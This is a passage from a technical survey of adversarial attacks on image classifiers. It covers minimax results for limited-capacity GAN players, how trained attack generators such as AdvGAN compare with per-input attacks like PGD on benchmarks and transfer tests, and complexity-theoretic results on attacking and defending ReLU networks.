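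A GAN with a limited generator can still have an equilibrium. Farnia and Ozdaglar also consider data narrower than anything the generator can produce. In that case, for two GANs based on Wasserstein distances, the generator closest to the data is part of an equilibrium.

They also tested whether ordinary training ends at an equilibrium. They trained three standard kinds of GAN on handwritten digits and on photographs of faces, for 200,000 generator steps each, then froze the discriminator and trained only the generator for another 10,000 steps. At an equilibrium, this extra training could not have improved the generator's objective. In all six experiments the objective improved rapidly while the images lost all their quality, so the trained pairs were not at equilibrium, even though they had been producing good images.

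Farnia and Ozdaglar propose a weaker goal, the proximal equilibrium, in which the discriminator may adjust slightly whenever the generator changes. When they repeated the test with this adjustment allowed, one GAN's images kept most of their quality. This adjustment suits a game in which one side moves first and the other replies.

An attacker who sees the classifier first does not need an equilibrium, only a good reply to that classifier. An attacker who must commit first can still look for the generator with the best worst-case result, which can exist even when an equilibrium does not. But without an equilibrium, alternating updates may have no stable point, and the attacker could do better by seeing the classifier first.

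### A minimax theorem for limited players

Gidel and colleagues gave a three-step proof to explain why training a single pair of networks often works, even though the usual theorems require mixtures.

The first step takes all the models that networks of a given size can represent and adds their mixtures and averages. A player that generates data may mix distributions, and a player that computes a function may average functions. Both enlarged sets are convex, so under some technical conditions a standard minimax theorem applies, and the value of the game is the same whichever player commits first. This value depends on the size of the original networks, unlike the value of a game between players of unlimited capacity.

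The second step replaces the possibly infinite mixtures with finite ones. As in the work of Arora and colleagues, a random sample from an ideal mixture is nearly as good as the full mixture. The sample size needed grows with the number of parameters in the opponent and with the inverse square of the tolerance.

The third step builds each finite mixture or average into a single larger network. For functions, K networks side by side, with their outputs averaged in the last layer, form one network that represents the average exactly. For distributions, the construction assumes that the noise is a single number between 0 and 1. It gives each of K small generators an equal part of that range and approximates the jumps between the parts with steep ramps.

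The resulting theorem compares large networks with p parameters against smaller opponents with p_ε parameters. It proves that there is a pair of large networks for which the choice between moving first and moving second matters by no more than a small tolerance, as long as the opponents are small. In the theorem, ε stands for this tolerance and not for the attacker's budget, and every parameter lies between −R and R. The opponents can have at least this many parameters:

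p_ε ≥ C·ε·√(p / log(R√p/ε))

With 100 million parameters, R = 1 and a tolerance of 0.01, the logarithm is about 13.8 and the bound is about 27C. The appendix gives C as 1/(2B), where B is the payoff's largest absolute value, so for payoffs between −1 and 1 the guarantee covers opponents with about 13 parameters. If one of the players generates a distribution, the joins between the parts of the noise reduce this by 6, to about 7, which is the number of parameters in a network with one noise input, two hidden units and one output.

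Even this overstates the guarantee for generators. The combined generator matches the desired mixture only up to an error of 1/R in total variation distance. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. It never exceeds 1, so any two distributions satisfy the guarantee when R = 1. Raising R to 1,000 makes the error small but reduces the opponents to about 5 parameters. The proof also requires the opponents' parameters to be no larger than about 0.00005 here, and a generator with such small weights produces almost the same output whatever the noise.

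The bound improves slowly with size. To cover opponents with 1,000 parameters at the same tolerance, the formula requires about 800 billion parameters, even in the easier case where both players choose functions. These are worst-case figures, and actual games may need far smaller mixtures. Gidel and colleagues note that in a GAN, a single discriminator that always outputs ½ may be enough.

Their experiment is more encouraging. In the Colonel Blotto game, two players divide equal armies among several battlefields without seeing each other's choice, and each tries to win as many battlefields as possible. The researchers trained one small generator for each player on a smoothed version with three battlefields. Each generator received 16 noise numbers, so the theorem did not apply. Over 40 runs, the average advantage of a best response over the trained player shrank during training, and the players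 learned to avoid easily beaten strategies such as putting all their troops in one place.

### What carries over to attack generators

The theorem does not cover the game of Bose and colleagues, partly because the second step of its proof assumes that averaging two classifiers also averages their losses. This fails for cross-entropy, which is not linear in the classifier. If one classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.1, their losses are about 0.11 and 2.30, with an average of 1.20. A classifier that averages the two probabilities gives the label 0.5 and has a loss of about 0.69.

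The generators differ too, since those in the theorem take only one noise number as input, while an attack generator also receives an image and its label. The image could be counted as extra noise, but the generator would then have hundreds of noise numbers, and Gidel and colleagues leave open even the case of two.

The theorem also does not limit how far each output may lie from a particular input. The first two steps still work with such a limit, because a mixture of attacks that stay within it also stays within it. But in the third step, the output drops towards zero wherever two parts of the noise meet, and zero may be far outside the ball around the original image.

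We can still rebuild the attacker's half of the result with the construction of Arora and colleagues. T generators are drawn from the best random mixture of small attack generators and placed side by side in one network. Each receives the same image, label and noise, and a separate noise number selects one of them. The network then clips every pixel to within the budget of its original value, which ReLU units can do exactly. This keeps the few outputs that blend two generators inside the ball. If the classifiers' loss is bounded and varies smoothly with their parameters, the counting argument shows that this network does nearly as well as the full mixture against every classifier of a given size. The loss need not be linear in the classifier, because only the attacker uses a mixture.

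This argument supports a modest version of Bose and colleagues' claim that networks are "almost convex", but the small generators in the mixture may still miss attacks that a free attacker would find. The guarantee also holds only for a very large mixture. For classifiers with a million parameters, losses between 0 and 1 and a tolerance of 0.01, Gidel and colleagues' formula gives about 500 billion generators (taking their other constants to be 1).

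Much smaller mixtures can be useful in practice, at least for GANs. Arora and colleagues trained five generators and five discriminators together on CIFAR-10 and measured the Inception score, a common measure of image quality and variety. The mixture scored 7.72, compared with 7.16 for a single generator-discriminator pair of the same design and 7.34 for a single pair with about five times as many parameters. Real images scored 11.24.

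## How close do trained generators come to attacking each input directly?

Worst-case limits are a poor guide to how well attack generators perform in practice. Researchers have trained many generators since 2017 and compared them with per-input attacks. A fair comparison gives both methods the same target, budget and knowledge of the target, but few published tests meet all three conditions. In one test that comes close, a generator performed about one percentage point worse than the best per-input attacks. When the attacker can't inspect the target, some generators have beaten the per-input attacks available at the time, but a per-input attack has the best average result in a large benchmark from 2026.

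### Keeping the output inside the ball

The last layer of a network can output any number, so the designer has to add a step that enforces the budget. One option is to change each pixel by ε·tanh(a), where a is the last layer's output. Because tanh lies between −1 and 1, no pixel can change by more than ε. Another option is to clip each pixel's change at −ε and +ε. In *Generative Adversarial Perturbations*, Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues (2017) instead shrink the whole perturbation by a common factor whenever it is too large.

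Suppose the budget is 0.03 and the network outputs changes of 0.06, 0.01, −0.02 and 0.03 to four pixels. Clipping reduces only the first change, to 0.03. Shrinking halves all four, to 0.03, 0.005, −0.01 and 0.015. Shrinking preserves the pattern but leaves much of the ℓ∞ budget unused, unless the generator learns to change every pixel by the same magnitude. Poursaeed and colleagues saw generators learn this when trained under an ℓ∞ limit to produce one perturbation for all images. With any of these methods, a final clip keeps each pixel's brightness in the valid range.

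Other designers only penalise large changes during training, as in AdvGAN, so an altered image may still fall outside the ball.

### Three ways to fall short

To train a generator, researchers freeze the classifier, feed it images the generator has altered, and use the gradient of the classifier's loss to update the generator's parameters. This optimises the parameters for average performance over many images, whereas PGD uses the same gradient to adjust the pixels of a single image.

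A trained generator can fall short of attacking each input directly in three ways. Suppose the best perturbations in the ball would fool a classifier on 95% of new images. Limited capacity might reduce this to 92%, because no network of the chosen design can compute the best perturbation for every image. Training might then miss the best parameters and produce a generator that fools the classifier on only 84% of the training images. On new images, the rate might fall to 80%.

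A per-input attack can move to any point in the ball and works directly on the image in question, so it avoids the first and last problems, but its search can still be imperfect. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) compares PGD with momentum, which carries over part of each earlier step, with APGD, which adjusts its own step size. The PGD runs tended to level off below the highest loss that APGD found, at every step size tested. A generator that beats PGD may therefore still be well short of the best per-input attack.

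Published tests usually give only the success rate on new images, which combines the effects of all three causes. A few results offer clues about which cause matters most.

### Adversarial Transformation Networks

Baluja and Fischer (2017), in *Adversarial Transformation Networks*, trained a separate network for each wrong label they wanted the classifier to output. One part of the training loss penalised the distance between the original and altered images. The other compared the classifier's output with a reordered version of its original output, in which the target label came first and the rest kept their order. For example, if the target was 7, an image of a 3 that the classifier ranked as 3, 8, 5 should become one that it ranked as 7, 3, 8, 5. They hoped that preserving the order would keep the changes small.

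The networks had no fixed budget, so their success depended on the weight of the distance penalty. On MNIST, one design fooled the classifier 69.1% of the time with a weight of 0.010 and 95.9% with a weight of 0.001, but the lower weight also made the digits harder to recognise. Another experiment applied ten generators in sequence to each of 1,000 digits. All ten steps succeeded for 741 digits, but by the ninth step most images were severely degraded and usually unrecognisable.

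When each of the ten generators started from the original digit instead, all ten succeeded on only 283 of the 1,000 digits. Generators of this design had an average success rate of 82.5%. If their failures had been independent, all ten would have succeeded on fewer than 18% of the digits. The actual share was 28%, so some digits were evidently hard for several generators at once.

The experiments on photographs suggest that training can matter more than size. Baluja and Fischer attacked a large image classifier with two kinds of generator, some that redraw the whole image and others that compute a perturbation to add to it. A design with 3.4 million parameters made the classifier label 88.1% of test images "volcano" when it redrew them, but only 0.2% when it added a perturbation. The largest network, with 234 million parameters, failed on every image with volcano as the target, although the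 researchers had chosen the training settings in trial runs with that target. It succeeded on 79% to 86% of images for three other targets. All the generators used the same settings, and each trained on only about 128,000 images.

Some of these networks mostly ignored the image they received. One added roughly the same ghostly football to every photograph.

### One perturbation for every image

A perturbation that works on most images is called universal. Poursaeed and colleagues trained generators to produce universal perturbations, and others to compute a different one for each image. They tested both kinds on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, with an ℓ∞ budget of 10 brightness steps out of 256. The table gives the share of images on which the classifier changed its answer:

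| Classifier | Universal perturbation | Separate perturbation for each image |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 83.7% | 80.8% |
| VGG-19 | 80.1% | 84.1% |
| Inception-v3 | 82.7% | 98.3% |

In the VGG-16 row, the generator that adapted to each image fell at least 2.9 points short of the best possible success rate. This can be worked out without a per-input attack for comparison. An attacker free to choose a perturbation for each image could use the universal perturbation on all of them, so the best possible rate is at least 83.7%. The generator may have been unable to produce a fixed pattern from changing inputs, or training may have failed to find weights that do so.

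The researchers also compared their universal perturbations with those of an older algorithm that builds a universal perturbation step by step. Both methods had the same targets and budgets. With an ℓ∞ budget of 10, the generator did better on VGG-16 (83.7% against 78.8%). Under an ℓ2 limit, it did better on both VGG networks but worse on ResNet-152 (79.5% against 88.5%).

### AdvGAN and the MNIST challenge

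AdvGAN trains its generator with a discriminator and a penalty on large changes. When Xiao and colleagues tested it, they also set a hard ℓ∞ limit of 0.3 on MNIST and 8 brightness steps on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, the full design succeeded 98.3% of the time. Removing the discriminator lowered this to 91.1%, and using a simpler loss like that of Baluja and Fischer lowered it to 86.2%. All three versions had the same limit, so the training loss alone changed the success rate by up to 12 points.

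Xiao and colleagues also built attacks on undefended classifiers and tested them on versions trained to resist attack. AdvGAN had a higher success rate than both FGSM and a slower optimisation attack in 14 of 15 comparisons. On a CIFAR-10 network trained with Mądry and colleagues' method, for example, AdvGAN succeeded 29.5% of the time, compared with 22.8% for FGSM and 21.4% for the optimisation attack. These were transfer attacks, because none of the attackers knew about the defence, so we can't tell from the results which method finds the higher loss when the attacker has full access to the network.

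A public contest provides better evidence. In *mnist challenge*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) invited researchers to attack a network they had trained to resist changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. Entrants submitted altered versions of all 10,000 MNIST test digits. The score was the network's accuracy on these images, so a lower score meant a stronger attack. The organisers kept the network's weights secret until October 2017, then opened a second leaderboard for attackers who had them. They had also published the weights of a similar network, which Xiao and colleagues used for their white-box tests.

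| Attack | Network | Attacker had its weights | Remaining accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Public | Yes | 95.23% |
| PGD | Public | Yes | 93.66% |
| Optimisation attack | Public | Yes | 91.69% |
| AdvGAN | Public | Yes | 88.93% |
| PGD, one run per image | Secret | Yes | 92.52% |
| PGD, 50 random restarts | Secret | Yes | 89.62% |
| Best entry (2021) | Secret | Yes | 88.00% |
| PGD on three similar networks | Secret | No | 93.54% |
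| AdvGAN | Secret | No | 92.76% |

On the public network, AdvGAN was stronger than every per-input attack the researchers ran. However, their PGD result there is close to that of a single PGD run on the secret network, where 50 restarts lowered accuracy by another 2.9 points. A similar improvement on the public network would have closed more than half of the gap between PGD and AdvGAN.

Accuracy was 0.93 points lower under the best per-input attack on the secret network than under AdvGAN on the public one. But the two networks differ. Under FGSM, for example, accuracy was about one point higher on the secret network than on the public one. We therefore can't tell from the contest whether AdvGAN was slightly weaker than the best per-input attacks or equally strong, but we can rule out a large gap on networks like these.

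Access to the weights made more difference than the choice of method. The secret network kept an accuracy of 92.76% against AdvGAN, which did not have its weights, and 88.00% against the best per-input attack, which did. AdvGAN's own result with the weights of the similar network suggests that most of this 4.8-point difference came from access to the weights rather than from the use of a generator.

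In another experiment, Xiao and colleagues kept the generator's design but assumed an attacker who could query a CIFAR-10 network without inspecting it. The attacker trained a stand-in to copy the network's classifications. When the stand-in was trained only on ordinary images, AdvGAN fooled the target network 10.3% of the time. When it was also trained on the target's classifications of AdvGAN's altered images, the rate rose to 78.5%.

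### Attacking a network nobody can query

Bose and colleagues attacked networks without even querying them. They trained a generator against a stand-in classifier that kept learning to resist it, then tested the generator on other networks. They compared it with four per-input attacks designed to transfer well, each of which ran for 100 steps on a stand-in and used techniques such as momentum or random resizing of the image before each step. All the attacks had the same ℓ∞ budget, 0.3 on MNIST and about 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

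In the first experiment, the attackers knew the target's architecture but not its training data, and worked with a separate sample of similar images. On CIFAR-10, the generator fooled the target 87.0% of the time, against 84.0% for the best rival, the random-resizing attack. On MNIST, the two tied at 89.5%. In an easier version of the CIFAR-10 test, where the attackers could use the target's full training data, the random-resizing and momentum attacks reached 99.9% and the generator 98.5%. The generator lost its advantage on CIFAR-10 once the stand-in model resembled the target more closely.

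The generator's lead over other attacks was often larger when the target's architecture differed from the stand-in's. With DenseNet-121 as the stand-in and ResNet-18 as the target, the generator caused an error rate of 97.3%, compared with 69.1% for the next-best attack.

Mądry and colleagues had trained the CIFAR-10 network in their challenge to resist attack. The generator raised its error rate from 12.9% to 21.6%, while the best rival raised it to 17.2%. Attackers with full access to a network of this kind had raised its error to about 54%, but the gap is a poor measure of the generator's capacity because much of it must come from not knowing the target network. The rivals could search freely within the ball and still did worse than the generator.

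Although the attacks had equal knowledge of the target, the rivals attacked a fixed stand-in while the generator's stand-in adapted during training, so these tests did not isolate the effect of using a generator. Bose and colleagues also found that training their stand-in to resist other attacks, such as PGD, consistently made the generator more effective. A per-input attack on that hardened stand-in might have improved too, but they do not report one.

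An appendix gives results for a stand-in of another design, the Wide ResNet. The table compares error rates for the best per-input attack on each target and two versions of the generator:

| Target | Best per-input attack | Generator, first version | Generator, second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 69.1% | 40.8% | 86.2% |
| ResNet-18 | 88.6% | 70.6% | 94.1% |
| Wide ResNet | 99.9% | 98.5% | 81.1% |
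| DenseNet-121 | 91.2% | 88.2% | 93.1% |
| Inception-v3 | 91.5% | 89.6% | 89.2% |

The first version did worse than the best rival on every target. The paper's headline figure, an average improvement of 29.9% over the best rival, covers only the other three stand-ins. The second version beat the rivals on three targets but became 17 points weaker on Wide ResNets, the design it had trained against.

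### Why a weaker attack can transfer better

A per-input attack exploits the stand-in's greatest weaknesses, some of which the target may not share. Suppose only two features of an image matter and the perturbation's ℓ2 norm can be at most 1. The stand-in gives the features weights of 3 and 4, the target gives them 3 and 0, and both networks classify the image correctly with a margin of 2.5. The strongest attack on the stand-in moves the first feature by 0.6 and the second by 0.8. It lowers the stand-in's margin by 5 but the target's by only 1.8, so the target still classifies the image correctly. An attack that moves only the first feature, by 1, lowers both margins by 3 and makes both networks misclassify the image.

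Even without a generator, an attack that is less successful on the network it was built on can be more successful on another. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, built attacks on a ResNet-50 and tried them on other networks. FGSM, which takes a single step, fooled the ResNet-50 49.2% of the time, while a version that takes ten smaller steps fooled it 99.6% of the time. On VGG-16, however, FGSM succeeded 54.6% of the time and the ten-step version 36.5%.

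Generators may benefit in a similar way. A generator uses the same parameters for many images, which favours regular patterns that work across images over quirks of the stand-in near one image. In the game of Bose and colleagues, the stand-in also keeps adapting, so a weakness specific to one version soon stops being useful. This explanation is plausible, but none of the experiments described here isolates this effect from other differences between the attacks.

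Using a trained generator does not guarantee that attacks transfer to other classifiers. One of Baluja and Fischer's designs fooled its own target 82.5% of the time but four other MNIST classifiers only 7.7% to 28.9% of the time. Even a classifier with the same architecture as the target, trained from a different starting point, was fooled by only 15.7% of the attacks. These generators had a harder task, since they aimed for a particular wrong label and tried to change the classifier's other outputs as little as possible.

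Retraining the same design against three classifiers at once, with the same distance penalty, raised success on the two classifiers left out of training from 15.7% to 34.7% and from 28.9% to 64.1%. Poursaeed and colleagues found a much smaller effect with universal perturbations. Perturbations trained on VGG-16 and VGG-19 together fooled ResNet-152 on 54.1% of images, compared with 52.2% for those trained on VGG-16 alone. The two VGG networks are closely related, so the second may have added little new information.

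### Generators up to 2026

Later designers have mostly changed what the generator learns to disrupt. According to *NAT* (2025), early generators were trained to raise the classifier's final loss. Later ones were trained to disturb its internal features, the intermediate values it uses to compute an answer, and some also used guidance from CLIP, a model that links images with text. *NAT* targets individual neurons. An attack is more likely to transfer to other networks if it disrupts a feature that many networks compute in some form than if it disrupts a detail of one network's last layer.

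The benchmark by Wang and colleagues compares generators and per-input attacks under the same conditions: 1,000 photographs, an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255, eight ordinary networks and five defences. Each average below covers all 13 targets, including the ResNet-50 that the per-input attacks used as their stand-in. ViT is a vision transformer, a design very different from ResNet-50 and VGG-16.

| Attack | Kind | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | ViT | Average |
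|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM (ten small steps) | Per-input | 99.6% | 36.5% | 7.5% | 27.7% |
| DIM (random resizing) | Per-input | 98.7% | 71.0% | 27.5% | 49.6% |
| OPS (random changes to image and stand-in) | Per-input | 99.8% | 98.8% | 90.6% | 91.2% |
| GE-AdvGAN | Generator | 68.1% | 90.1% | 18.1% | 52.2% |
| CDTP | Generator | 97.1% | 99.2% | 38.3% | 69.6% |
| LTP | Generator | 99.6% | 99.8% | 53.5% | 75.1% |
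| DiffAttack | Generator (diffusion) | 92.3% | 51.3% | 30.7% | 48.2% |

LTP, which disturbs internal features, had the highest average of the seven generators in the benchmark. Only a few per-input attacks scored higher, though one of them, OPS, beat it by 16 points. The random-resizing attack, which was the strongest competing method in most of Bose and colleagues' tests, now scores far lower. Wang and colleagues warn that many papers on transfer have used weak baselines, and that several newer attacks do not outperform older ones under equal conditions.

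ResNet-50 was the benchmark's default stand-in, but the results for generators don't include which network each one trained against. GE-AdvGAN scored 22 points higher on VGG-16 than on ResNet-50, so it may have trained against a different network. If LTP trained against ResNet-50, its 99.6% success rate there nearly matches the best per-input results. Even then, its perturbations may not be as damaging, because nearly every attack fools the stand-in at this budget, and the success rate doesn't measure how far each attack raises the loss.

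The choice of stand-in model can matter as much as the method of attack. A per-input attack with momentum averaged 38.3% in the benchmark, while DRA, which adjusts the stand-in before running a per-input search, averaged 86.4%. The generator alone may therefore not explain the results of Bose and colleagues, whose stand-in also had special training.

Against an adversarially trained network, the best generators lost nearly all their advantage. LTP caused errors on 41.1% of images and CDTP on 42.1%, compared with 40.0% for plain FGSM and 60.9% for OPS.

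*Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* (2019), which introduced CDTP, proposes a generator that does not need to train on the kind of images it will attack. It can train on paintings or cartoons and then alter ordinary photographs. This suggests that inputs outside the training set need not be the main obstacle, at least when the generator learns patterns that work on almost any picture.

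Similar results appear for sparse attacks, which change only a few pixels (an ℓ0 budget). *Density Feedback Control for Transferability of Generative Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes gradient-based searches as strong on the network they attack but limited on unseen ones. According to the paper, TSAA, a generator from 2022, transfers better and attacks much faster.

### Which generators respect a norm bound

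Success rates are comparable only if the attackers obey the same limit, and generators differ in how strictly they do so:

| Generator | What limits its output | Guaranteed to stay in a norm ball? |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Transformation Networks | Penalty on distance | No |
| AdvGAN | Penalty on large changes | Only with an added hard limit, as in its tests |
| Generative Adversarial Perturbations | Shrinking, then clipping to valid brightness | Yes |
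| Adversarial Example Games | Scaled tanh layer | Yes |
| CDTP | Projection into the ball | Yes |
| DiffAttack | Similarity to the original in a diffusion model's attention maps | Not by its design |

Some generators deliberately ignore the perturbation limit. *Customizing an Adversarial Example Generator with Class-Conditional GANs* (2018) presents a network that generates new images instead of perturbing existing ones. Its designers tested it on the MNIST challenge, although it could not easily obey the limit of 0.3 per pixel and they thought it should not have to. They conceded that comparing it with attacks that did obey the limit was somewhat unfair.

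Diffusion-based attacks raise the same difficulty. DiffAttack alters the compressed representation from which a diffusion model produces an image, and a small change there can move many pixels at once. It aims to keep the image looking natural, which is a different goal from staying within ε. The benchmark sets a general limit of 16/255 but, unlike for CDTP, does not mention projecting DiffAttack's output into the ball.

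DiffAttack's average of 48.2% gives no sign that diffusion models come closer to a free attacker than one-pass generators do, though in theory they might, because they handle separate clusters of outputs better. Wang and colleagues attribute DiffAttack's weaker transfer to its prioritising changes that people won't notice. It was the only diffusion-based attack among the seven generators, so its result may reflect that priority more than the limits of diffusion models.

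## What if the attacker has limited computing power?

An input counts towards adversarial risk if its ball contains a damaging point, however long that point would take to find, but a real attacker has to find it with limited computing power. Theorists usually consider a search feasible if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Trying every string of n bits does not run in polynomial time, because each extra bit doubles the number of strings.

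### Finding the worst perturbation

Attacking a classifier is in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, because anyone can check a proposed perturbation by measuring it and running the classifier. In *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, Marro and Lombardi (2023) prove that deciding whether a ReLU network has an adversarial example in a given ℓ∞ ball is NP-complete, which means it is in NP and as hard as any problem in that class. Unless P = NP, meaning that every problem in NP can also be solved in polynomial time, no polynomial-time attack succeeds on every network that has such an example.

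Proofs of this kind turn a logic puzzle into a network. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, needs only one hidden layer. The puzzle has m clauses, such as "A or B or not C", and asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all. Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1. If the three terms of a clause have the values a, b and c (where "not C" has the value 1 − C), the clause adds this to the network's output:

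⅔ · [ReLU(a − ½) + ReLU(b − ½) + ReLU(c − ½)] − ReLU((a + b + c)/3 − ⅓)

The result is ⅓ − 0 = ⅓ with one true term, 1 − ⅔ = ⅓ with three, and 0 with none. Values between 0 and 1 can't raise the maximum, because rounding them never lowers the total output. The highest possible output is therefore m/3 if the puzzle has a solution and at most (m − 1)/3 if it has none. The permitted inputs form the ℓ∞ ball of radius ½ around the point whose entries are all ½, so an attacker who could always find the highest output in a ball could solve every such puzzle.

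Relaxing the problem does not necessarily make it easier. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) shows that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee to estimate the smallest damaging change, measured by the total change across all input numbers, within a factor of about ln n for a network of n neurons. Soltanalian found that, under a standard assumption, no exact method is fast on average for every network, even after random noise with a standard deviation of about 0.0005 has shifted every weight, so the difficulty does not always depend on exactly balanced weights.

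### Why gradient search usually works

These results concern the hardest possible networks. Soltanalian states that the theorem does not imply that typical trained networks are hard. An attacker also rarely needs the worst point in the ball, because any misclassified point will do.

Marro and Lombardi measured how much attackers lose by using imperfect searches. On small MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, they computed the exact distance to the nearest misclassified point and compared it with the distances found by seven heuristic attacks. Together, the seven attacks overestimated the distance by only 2.0% to 4.7% on average.

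Gradient search provably finds adversarial examples for some networks with random weights. *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) proves this for networks in which each layer is smaller than the one before. For most inputs, gradient descent finds a damaging change whose ℓ2 size is roughly the length of the input divided by √d, where d is the number of entries. With 784 pixels, that is about 1/28 of the input's length, ignoring constants and logarithms. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (2021) proves that one step is enough for a wide range of random two-layer networks. Their output is typically about 1 in size, and a step of length about 1 changes its sign. Training changes the weights, so these theorems don't cover trained networks, but they show that gradient search can succeed without any special weakness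 in the network.

### What error-correcting codes gain from a bounded channel

In coding theory, limiting the adversary's computing power makes a large difference. A sender encodes a message as a longer block of bits, a noisy channel flips some of them, and a receiver tries to recover the message. The classical worst-case channel has unlimited computing power and may flip any bits, up to a maximum number. This channel resembles a free attacker with an ℓ0 budget, and the receiver corresponds to the classifier.

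Unless the blocks are exponentially longer than the messages, the receiver can be sure of the message only if this channel flips less than a quarter of the bits. In a code with many messages, at least two blocks differ in about half their bits or fewer. If the channel flips half of those differing bits, which is at most about a quarter of the block, the result is midway between the two blocks, and the receiver can't tell which one the sender meant.

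In *Optimal Error Correction Against Computationally Bounded Noise*, Micali, Peikert and colleagues raise the limit from a quarter to almost a half by assuming that the channel runs in polynomial time, an idea that Lipton proposed in 1994. In their method, the sender computes a digital signature from the message and a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without the secret key can sign a new message in polynomial time.

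The receiver lists every message that could plausibly have produced the damaged block, then discards those without a valid signature. Other messages with valid signatures exist, but the channel lacks the computing power to find them. It may still reuse old signed messages, so the sender numbers each one and the receiver keeps the latest. For a block of 1,000 bits, this method raises the tolerable number of errors from just under 250 to almost 500.

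### Signing every input

Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, apply the same idea to classification. They start with any task and any classifier h for it, however vulnerable, and build a new task whose examples arise as follows:

1. Draw an input x and its label y from the original task.
2. Generate a new pair of keys and sign x with the secret key.
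3. Encode the public key with an error-correcting code, so that a reader can recover it even after many of its bits change.
4. Combine x, the signature and the encoded public key into one longer input with the label y, and leave out the secret key.

The new classifier recovers the public key and checks the signature. If the signature is valid, the classifier outputs h(x), and otherwise it rejects the input. An attacker wins by getting a wrong label for an altered input without triggering a rejection, and has four options:

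| What the attacker changes | Result |
|---|---|
| x only | The signature no longer matches, so the classifier rejects the input |
| The signature only | x is the same, so the classifier outputs h(x) as before or rejects the input |
| x and the signature | The attacker must forge a signature, which takes too long |
| x, the signature and the key | The attacker can sign with a new key, but replacing the encoded key exceeds the budget |

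Suppose the signature has 100 bits, the code can correct 1,000 changed bits in the key, and the attacker may change 200 bits in total. An attacker with unlimited time can alter 100 bits of x, try all 2^100 (about 10^30) signatures and submit a valid one. Suppose also that h gets 5% of unaltered inputs wrong and that 45% of inputs have a damaging change of at most 100 bits. The new classifier's adversarial error is then at least 45% against this attacker, but stays at practically 5% against one limited to polynomial time.

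The distance limit still matters because anyone can generate keys. An attacker who could submit any input would sign a damaging one with a new key.

A classifier that has to label a traffic sign can't always refuse to answer. Garg and colleagues therefore give a second construction that never refuses an input. It repeats the signature many times so that the attacker can't alter every copy. Attackers with limited computing power cause almost no errors in this construction, while those with unlimited power reduce the classifier to guessing between two labels.

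Garg and colleagues also prove a converse. If the examples are easy to generate, any substantial gap between bounded and unbounded attackers can be used to generate logic puzzles that almost always have solutions but that no efficient algorithm can solve. A defence of this kind must therefore rest on some hard computational problem. They also cite Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, who show that a polynomial-time attacker can find small damaging changes when the entries of each input are independent and the budget counts changed entries. Computational limits therefore offer little protection in that setting.

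### When computation limits the defender

Limits on computing power can also hurt the defender. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) constructs a task with a robust classifier that a learner with unlimited time could find from relatively few examples. But no efficient learner can find it if it relies only on averages over the data, as most standard training methods do. *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) extends the result to all efficient learners under a standard cryptographic assumption.

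Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019), in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, give a simpler example. It uses a pseudorandom function F, which turns a string x into a bit that looks like a coin toss to anyone without a secret key k. The two classes are

class 0: (0, Encode(x, F(x)))

class 1: (1, Encode(x, 1 − F(x)))

where Encode is an error-correcting code. An ordinary classifier only has to read the first bit. An attacker sets that bit to 0 in every input, which takes no computing power to speak of. The classifier must then decode the rest and compare the last bit with F(x). This is easy with k, even after changes to an eighth of the bits, but no efficient learner can work out how to do it from examples.

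Replacing F with a function that no efficient algorithm can compute leaves only inefficient robust classifiers. The attacker is efficient in both versions, so limiting the attacker to polynomial time would not help the defender.

Marro and Lombardi find a related imbalance in ReLU networks. Under a standard conjecture, deciding whether any choice of parameters rules out every damaging change is strictly harder than deciding whether a damaging change exists, even for a single input. The defender can reverse the imbalance by waiting until an input arrives and then running an exact attack around it to check whether its label is stable. This defence is NP-hard to run, but defeating it with a larger perturbation is even harder.

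### Attackers and defenders with fixed budgets

Polynomial time is a coarse limit, since it treats a running time and its square alike. Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, measure computation by the size of a circuit, roughly the number of elementary operations. They also let the attacker submit any inputs that the defender can't distinguish from ordinary ones, rather than only those within a norm ball.

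They define a transferable attack as one procedure that fools every defender up to a given size without seeing the defender's model. This is much stronger than the transfer measured between particular networks. They prove that every learnable classification task has at least one of a transferable attack, a defence, or a watermark. A watermark here is a set of planted errors that someone who copies the model can neither detect nor remove.

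Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, show that the watermark is unnecessary. If a classification task is learnable with somewhat less than √S operations, at least one of the following exists:

- an attack of size about S that fools every defender of size below about √S;
- a defence of size about S that withstands every attacker of size below about √S.

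If S is 10^12, the weaker side has about a million operations, ignoring constants and logarithms. The proof uses a zero-sum game between small attackers and small defenders. By the minimax theorem, one side has a good random mixture of circuits, and a sample from that mixture does nearly as well. The sample needs roughly √S circuits of size √S, for a total size of S. If the attackers win, their mixture is the transferable attack. If the defenders win, the defender publishes an ordinary classifier and uses the mixture to flag suspicious inputs, partly by checking whether the mixture and the classifier disagree.

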